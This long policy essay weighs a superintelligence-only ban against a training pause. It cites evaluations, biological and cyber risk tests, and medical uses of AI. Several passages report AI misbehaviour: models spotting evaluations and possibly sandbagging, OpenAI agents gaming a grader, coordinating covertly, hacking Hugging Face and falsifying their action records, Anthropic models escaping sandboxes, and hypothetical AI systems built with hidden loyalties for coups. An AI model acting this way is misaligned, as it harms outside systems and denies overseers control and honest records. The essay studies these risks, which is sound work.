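Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and tested whether models could tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better when the transcripts showed an AI agent at work. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, and newer ones may be better at this.

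A model that recognises a test might still do its best. But it might also behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately do badly, which would lead a regulator to underestimate what it could do elsewhere. Reading the model's written reasoning could help to catch this, but that safeguard was already weakening with Astra.

### An illustrative overshoot

Suppose a law bans any model with a time horizon above 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This limit is hypothetical and is meant to illustrate how early a regulator would have to act.

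1. Horizons double every four months, and three months pass between the test and the halt. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7.
2. The test may also read too low. The top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was 55 hours and its estimate was 16, so the true value could be about 3.4 times the estimate.
3. Together, these make a factor of about 5.8.
4. Dividing 160 by 5.8 gives 28, so the regulator should order a halt when the test shows 28 hours.

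If the halt came only after the test showed 160 hours, the true horizon by then could be about 925 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work.

| Change to the example | Margin needed | Measured horizon at which to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8-fold | 28 hours |
| Horizons double every seven months | 4.6-fold | 35 hours |
| Horizons double every two months | 9.7-fold | 16 hours |
| The halt comes two weeks after the test | 3.7-fold | 43 hours |
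| The test is exact | 1.7-fold | 95 hours |

At the current pace, better tests would help more than faster regulators, because most of the margin comes from measurement error. The margin might still be too small, since the true value could lie outside METR's interval, and Sol's highest reading was at least 24 times its lowest. With an error that large, the regulator would have to stop at about four hours, well below Sol's lowest estimate.

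A three-month delay also isn't especially pessimistic. METR's standard test takes at least one or two weeks, and METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days for its pre-release assessment. A thorough investigation takes much longer. METR started work inside Anthropic on 12 August and published its findings on 5 November, 12 weeks later. A law could shorten the gap by making companies suspend training during each investigation, but then every serious test would require a small pause.

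A model's horizon doesn't show how dangerous it is. A model could handle month-long software projects and be harmless, while one with a much shorter horizon could help somebody make a biological weapon if the hard part took an expert only a few hours. The calculation shows how far a company might accidentally pass a chosen limit, but not whether a limit of 160 hours is safe, which is the bigger problem for a ban without a safety margin. The MIRI draft partly avoids both problems by limiting training compute, which an inspector can estimate without testing the model.

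### What a model can gain after training

A test result can also go out of date even if developers don't train a new model. They can give an existing model tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, let it reason for longer before answering, or fine-tune it. Any of these changes can alter how it performs on the same test.

Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the information the model keeps in view. METR tries to allow for such differences by choosing suitable software for each model and checking that the model had enough computation to finish. But a regulator can't test a model with methods that nobody has invented yet, so its result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

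Companies may also get more out of their models than outsiders can. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that companies run their own AIs with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is rough, but a company's use of a model may not resemble a two-week test. A law could require new tests after major changes, which would at least catch the improvements a company reported to the regulator.

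### AI that does AI research

Forecasts based on past trends would fail if AI itself started to speed up AI development. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how that could happen. A model takes over more of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does still more of the work, and each generation leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps to build the next. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

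AI companies' own figures suggest that AI systems are quickly taking on more AI research. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

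AI doing more of the work doesn't necessarily make progress faster, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more useful. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

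Anthropic had already set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

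On the central estimates, it may have fallen slightly short. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. But the estimates are uncertain enough that either view could be right. This is close to a real case of possible overshoot, except that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and saw far more than any regulator now could.

A regulator that tested models only at release would have even less warning of the trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 times in earlier figures and rose to 1.9 only when METR included new internal models.

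There is a fair amount of evidence against a general acceleration:

- **Other explanations.** Infobae reports METR's caution that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that one jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.
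- **OpenAI's results.** The 16.4 points a year on its version of the index are only 17% above Epoch's figure for the field. OpenAI's specialists also told the company that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind its newest models, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports.
- **Everyday work.** The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He says the gap is growing.
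- **Weak surveys.** Anthropic staff who used its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gives these informal polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey.

OpenAI's figures also have problems, because staff may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

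Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's research has probably sped up, but nobody has shown that the whole industry has doubled its pace. Still, a regulator could not safely assume that the old trend would hold for another year. Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

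### Whether to wait for better evidence

Some people would use these tests to trigger a later pause. Companies would keep developing AI until a model showed a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and continuing to run. They would then have to stop until they could show that it was safe to continue.

The case for this is quite strong. Safety researchers would get to study more powerful models, and those models could help with the research. Clearer evidence of danger might also persuade more people to support a pause and keep it going longer. Companies would find the rule easier to accept today, because it wouldn't yet require them to give anything up.

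Dickens argues that stopping will be harder once AI reaches human level than it is now, which counts against this plan. He also doubts that waiting would help safety research as much as its supporters hope. AI tends to be best at tasks with easily measured results, and improvements in capability are easier to measure than those in safety. METR's November tests fit this argument, since models did worse on tasks that needed judgement and fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could still save safety researchers a lot of time on coding and experiments, but they would save as much time for people trying to make AI more capable.

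Some developers hope to build a lead over their rivals and use it to work on safety at the last moment, but Dickens doubts they would judge the risk soberly then.

He also concedes that, by the time governments are ready to pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level. That makes the choice less stark, and so does the size of the margin. If horizons started doubling every two months, the regulator in the example would have to stop at a measured 16 hours, about what METR reported for Mythos Preview in May. In that case, a pause set at a 160-hour limit, with enough room for error, would have to start immediately.

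## Catastrophic risks from AI short of superintelligence

Critics of a superintelligence-only ban mainly worry about four ways the AI it leaves legal could cause a catastrophe: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI agents that escape human control, and a small group that uses AI to seize power. A laboratory trial, official tests and a real attack provide evidence on the first three. No AI system has caused a catastrophe yet, so in each case critics have to extrapolate from what AI has done so far.

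### Biological weapons

Many people fear that AI will enable amateurs to make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

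Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and people with AI tended to get further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

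The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a modest one. So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled their odds, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both how capable the novices were and how much the models would help them.

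A modest effect matters more when more people try. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups attempt a biological attack over a decade and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, the overall chance rises to about 13%. With a multiplier of 2.62, it rises to about 23%.

Real attackers would have a harder job in some ways, because the trial gave participants a working laboratory and the materials. But attackers might also have training, colleagues and more than eight weeks. The trial's biggest limitation is that the AI group mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

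For newer models, the most detailed public evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though the company said it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than with earlier models.

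Its strongest evidence of CB-2 abilities came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that, without AI, the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

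This was a small exercise, and the teams only had to write a plan. In other tests, Mythos 5 was poor at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and improve its chances of success. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

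Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same conclusions about both thresholds. In November the company again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that no team's report in one biology exercise had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with the decision but is not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch a dangerous model in advance. He also complains that the company does not say what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the September decision, also points out that Anthropic depends heavily on exercises with human experts.

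Some evidence suggests that people are trying to misuse these models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that those blocked included state-backed research groups. The wording "could support" is cautious because much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon is also useful for making vaccines.

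So far, AI has given beginners modest help in the laboratory and experts a lot of help with planning. The step from there to a pandemic is a projection, but not a far-fetched one, because Anthropic thinks its models, which are well below superintelligence, may already be able to help people who have basic training.

### Attacks on computer networks

The best public tests of hacking come from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. No model had solved its second simulation, "Cooling Tower", before the tests described here.

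| Model | Full attacks on "The Last Ones" | Full attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released a couple of months before. The later version improved on this without a new model release. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the best models have outgrown these simulations, which makes it harder to forecast what comes next.

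But these networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models access at the start. A bank or a power company has staff who watch for intruders, and an attacker has to get in first. The tests therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it could bring down a well-protected network.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started a programme costing more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accuse the company of exaggerating. They point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and was released with much less alarm. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, but the hacking ability is still real. Later in 2026, OpenAI rated its own GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking.

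Hacking ability also helps the people who defend networks. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says each round of work with Anthropic's models has left "fewer, subtler bugs to find" (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Attackers might still have the advantage for a while, because many organisations take months to install a fix. To be catastrophic, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off power, water or hospitals in many places at once and keep them off for weeks, which no AI system has come close to doing.

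### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. It is the best-documented case of AI agents getting out of control. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

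The cause was an attempt to cheat on a test:

1. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.
2. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another.
3. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the grader would also check how they had got each answer.
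4. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the models had anticipated, so the attack did not help them. The research model behind most of the attack had probably learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI found that it had increasingly tried to get round the limits of its training environment, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for doing so.

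OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Some divided up the work and assigned one another tasks. Others refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. METR also found that some agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications.

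The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then took over part of OpenAI's internal research system. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI could have noticed earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. In early July, its security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, then let the tests resume without realising what the agents had been doing.

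Outsiders can't fully check this part of the account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine. The investigators spent six days at the company and could not review the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

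OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and wrote that it "might be the last one we get". The incident supports part of the critics' case. The main model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and far from superintelligence. OpenAI never intended to release it, so even a law requiring a safety test before every release would not have covered it.

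This attack fell far short of a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. To take control permanently, agents would have to keep running after people tried to stop them, probably on computers that nobody could find or switch off.

Better safeguards might also have prevented the attack. OpenAI later calculated that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when running with the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, which it designed after it knew what to look for.

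Anthropic's newer models also seem less likely to break out. The company gave them more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak test environment, most of which they could solve only by leaving it. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour under suspected testing. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low".

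### Seizing power with AI

The fourth worry is that people who control AI could use it to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy.

A coup normally needs the help of many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse to obey. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty and sell them to the army or the government. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup. AI could also help existing leaders stay in power, because they would no longer need the cooperation of the people they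 govern.

The argument assumes that AI will outperform the best human experts in the fields that matter most for taking power. The shorter version of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A system could outperform experts in these fields without being a superintelligence as the 2025 Statement defines it, so the Statement would leave it legal. ControlAI's draft bill might cover such a system, because it defines a superintelligence by its ability to defeat the army and the police. But a president whom the army already obeys would not need a system with that ability.

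Today's models do not meet this assumption, except perhaps in some kinds of hacking. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these models matter anyway. It predicts that hacking ability like that of Mythos will spread quickly to other companies and eventually to freely available models. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's computer systems at a critical moment.

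These two arguments partly conflict. Forethought's third route requires a few people to have AI that nobody else has, while the post predicts that everyone will get it. If the ability spreads, more groups could cause disruption, but each would face opponents with similar tools, and disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it.

Another reason for doubt is that armies buy equipment slowly and would have to hand over a great many weapons to AI before human soldiers stopped mattering, which would give people time to notice and object. The plotters would also have to trust AI that nobody yet knows how to make fully reliable. But a reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that this is not very reassuring, because an unreliable AI trusted with enough power to take over a country might keep that power for itself.

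All of this is projection. There is no public evidence that anyone has attempted a coup with AI in any of these ways.

### Disasters that societies could survive

Defenders of a superintelligence-only ban can accept most of this and still reply that societies recover from disasters. The danger point concerns only irreversible catastrophe, so a disaster that society could recover from does not count, however terrible it is.

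The reply works best for cyberattacks. Engineers can restore data and replace damaged equipment, and Hugging Face was still in business after the attack. Recovery would be slow if attackers destroyed large machines that take years to build, but people know how to build them.

Pandemics are harder to judge. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and the countries it struck survived. An attacker could design a worse virus or release several at once, but making a pathogen that could end civilisation is much harder than making one that could kill a million people. The trial by Hong and colleagues and Anthropic's exercises provide some evidence about the smaller disaster and almost none about the larger one.

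The reply is weakest for seizures of power and loss of control. Dictators have usually lost power through revolts, defections, foreign armies or their own deaths. A regime with a loyal AI army would have less to fear from most of these. By definition, no one could switch off AI agents that had escaped for good. These two risks also have the least evidence of a catastrophe, since one has no known example and the only large example of the other ended within weeks.

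Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also separates reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses what misbehaving models could do inside the company. It considers both kinds likely to be mitigated.

Much of this disagreement is about values. Someone who cares mainly about human extinction or permanent tyranny could reasonably accept a higher legal limit in return for the benefits of AI, while someone who would do a great deal to prevent a million deaths should want a lower one. A disaster that society survives might also lead governments to act, as the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to tighten its controls. But relying on this would be a bad plan, because a country weakened by a pandemic or a cyberattack might be less able to deal with the next danger.

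### Whether other laws could handle these risks

Another reply is that a ban on superintelligence does not have to address every risk from AI, just as a law against drunk driving does not have to prevent speeding. Governments could deal with weaker systems through other laws, many of which they would need anyway.

The Hugging Face attack gives this reply some support. If OpenAI is right about its monitoring system, a law requiring such monitoring during tests might have prevented the break-in without stopping anyone from training a model. Similar laws could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, limit AI models' most dangerous biology features to vetted researchers, and have inspectors check military AI for hidden loyalties.

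Such laws depend on companies applying safeguards everywhere, and companies don't always do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for 11 months. The contractors were unlikely to be building weapons, but this was a serious gap in a safeguard the company considered important.

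Theft is a bigger problem. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones that anybody can download, to match its own models' hacking ability soon. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Once such a model is available, laws about access can't do much, and governments would have to rely on defences such as faster vaccine development and better-protected networks.

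A training pause would have some of the same gaps. Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra already exist, so a pause at today's frontier would leave their risks in place. But it would stop companies from training the next models, which might reach CB-2 or be much better at working together. The evidence on existing models is therefore a reason not to rely on either measure alone. It favours a pause over a superintelligence-only ban only to the extent that more capable models would be more dangerous and other laws could not keep up. More capable models seem likely to be more dangerous, judging by the steady rise in Anthropic's own estimates of biological risk. Whether other laws could keep up is largely a political question.

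### Whether a ban would use up the political will

Some critics fear that a superintelligence-only ban would make other laws less likely, much as opponents of the 1974 limit on nuclear tests feared that it would replace a comprehensive ban. Politicians might find a superintelligence-only ban especially tempting because no company would have to give up a product it already sells.

Nobody can test this directly without a ban in force, but arms control offers some comparisons. The comprehensive nuclear test ban came much later than the partial one, and the bans on biological and chemical weapons followed a similar pattern. Governments had discussed the two bans together, then separated them because an agreement on biological weapons was easier to reach. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993.

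These delays fit the critics' fear, but they don't prove that the easier treaty caused them. The nuclear and naval powers both later negotiated over what their first treaties had left out. The chemical treaty was also much stronger than the earlier biological one because, unlike that treaty, it had inspectors. On this record, a narrow agreement doesn't usually prevent a broader one, but the broader one may take a long time. AI is developing so quickly that a delay of even a few years could matter.

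However, Sanders and Casar, ControlAI and Tegmark are all campaigning for rules on weaker systems as well as a ban on superintelligence. Public alarm about superintelligence may have made it easier for them to ask for both.

But the sponsors of a bill don't control what a legislature passes. Companies would have good reason to fight the pause and the licensing rules, which would cost them money immediately, and much less reason to fight a ban on something they have not built. The most likely way for a broad bill to become a superintelligence-only ban is for Congress to remove everything else to get enough votes.

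Legislators could reduce this risk by writing further steps into the law. Both the 1974 test treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention committed governments to keep negotiating, but neither set a deadline. A ban on superintelligence could set one, for example by automatically imposing a pause if the legislature has not passed rules for weaker systems within a year.

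## How far medicine and science depend on general-purpose models

Stopping the training of larger models would also do harm, and defenders of a superintelligence-only ban expect much of it to fall on medicine and science. The best way to test this is to look at the AI systems doctors and scientists already use, and ask what kind of model each one depends on and how much compute that model took to train.

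Restrictions on AI could harm hospitals in three ways, which people who warn about the harm often confuse. A hospital could lose the use of a model it already runs, lose the right to adapt an existing model (for example, by fine-tuning it on patient records), or miss the gains from a larger model that nobody has trained yet. A training pause would mainly cause the last of these losses.

### Narrow models

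Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did far better than its rivals in a blind contest in 2020 to predict protein shapes for which the organisers already had laboratory measurements. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Judging by the published hardware and training time, AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the lowest ceiling in any of the draft laws and treaties.

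Narrow models also have some of the best clinical evidence. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most makers only had to show that their device was about as safe and effective as one already on sale. But one such product, the mammogram-reading program Transpara, went through a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women. Radiologists who used it found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% rarer in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

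There is early evidence for drugs too. Insilico Medicine used its own AI programs to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and design a molecule to act on that target. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

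In weather forecasting, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Training it took at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The European forecasting centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025, so meteorologists now check this kind of model against real weather every day.

### Large models trained on biological data

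Some newer models learn from biological sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They can do many tasks within biology but none outside it, so they fall between narrow and general-purpose models. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) built one called ESM3, which works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. They tested it by designing a protein that glows green:

1. They gave the model the arrangement of the few amino acids that produce the glow and had it design the rest.
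2. They made fewer than a hundred of the designs in the laboratory. One that was very different from known proteins glowed, but about 50 times more faintly than natural ones.
3. They used that protein as the starting point for a second batch.
4. One protein in the second batch glowed about as brightly as natural ones, although only 58% of its sequence matched its closest known relative.

This protein has no medical use yet, but the laboratory result is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. Training the largest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA, whose chips were used, says this was roughly 25 times the compute needed for the previous model, ESM2.

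*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At the usual six operations per parameter per letter, training would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Without special training for the task, Evo 2 predicted fairly accurately which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. The researchers checked these predictions against existing data, not by following patients.

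The most striking laboratory result from the Evo models came from smaller versions. Scientists at the Arc Institute fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the about 300 designs they tested produced working viruses. Training the smaller Evo 2 model took about 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much as the large one.

Most biological models are smaller still. Epoch AI found 1,196 released since September 2024, a count that also includes some frontier language models. Where developers reported training compute for biological models, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the largest runs used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier ones. Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data holds these models back more than a lack of compute. About one in five adapted an existing model, most often ESM2, so scientists who adapt models don't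 always start from a general-purpose one.

Biological models can carry risks too. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and found that the model was then poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes an American reporting rule, since revoked, that applied to biological sequence models trained with 10²³ FLOP or more, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. A law that exempted all biological models could therefore leave out some of the models that governments worry about most.

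### Adapting a general-purpose model

Google and Yale University built C2S-Scale by adapting Gemma 2, a fairly small general-purpose model, to work with data on which genes are active in a cell. Training the 27-billion-parameter base model on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The researchers were looking for a drug that would make tumours easier for the immune system to see, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and it identified silmitasertib, which, as far as is known, nobody had proposed for this purpose. In human cells in the laboratory, silmitasertib had no effect alone, but with a low dose of interferon, an immune signal, it raised the relevant marker by about 50%. Nobody had yet shown that this would help a patient.

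Google said its smaller models had missed this effect, which is some evidence that larger ones help. But the model that found it was still far below the frontier.

Google also adapted PaLM 2, an older general-purpose model, into AMIE, which interviews patients by text and suggests a diagnosis. In a blinded comparison on 159 cases, specialists rated AMIE above primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. But the patients were actors, and the doctors had to work by text chat, which most rarely do. Training PaLM 2 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on press reports of its size.

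### A clinical assistant in Kenya

The best evidence about a frontier model in ordinary medicine comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to read a red warning but can ignore its advice.

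*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. Of the patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, and OpenAI staff helped write it.

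In a later, larger test of patient outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. None of the researchers worked for OpenAI, though several worked for Penda.

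| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failed | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Died or went to hospital | 14 | 17 |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. AI might have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra failure per 1,000.

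With the AI tool, the officers had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and of choosing an appropriate treatment plan. The tool cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. But it made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fevers or treated high blood pressure.

The effect may have been small partly because officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. Most patients also recovered regardless, so a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths.

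Some patients may have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with making her check a baby more carefully. She heard a sign of a heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. One case can't show how often this happens.

### AI co-scientists and the disputed enzyme

Frontier models can also propose experiments. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses several copies of Gemini 2.0, which suggest hypotheses and criticise one another's. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. It proposed three kinds, two of which reduced scarring in liver tissue grown from human cells. Two drugs that Peltz chose himself did not. The result is encouraging but rests on only five comparisons.

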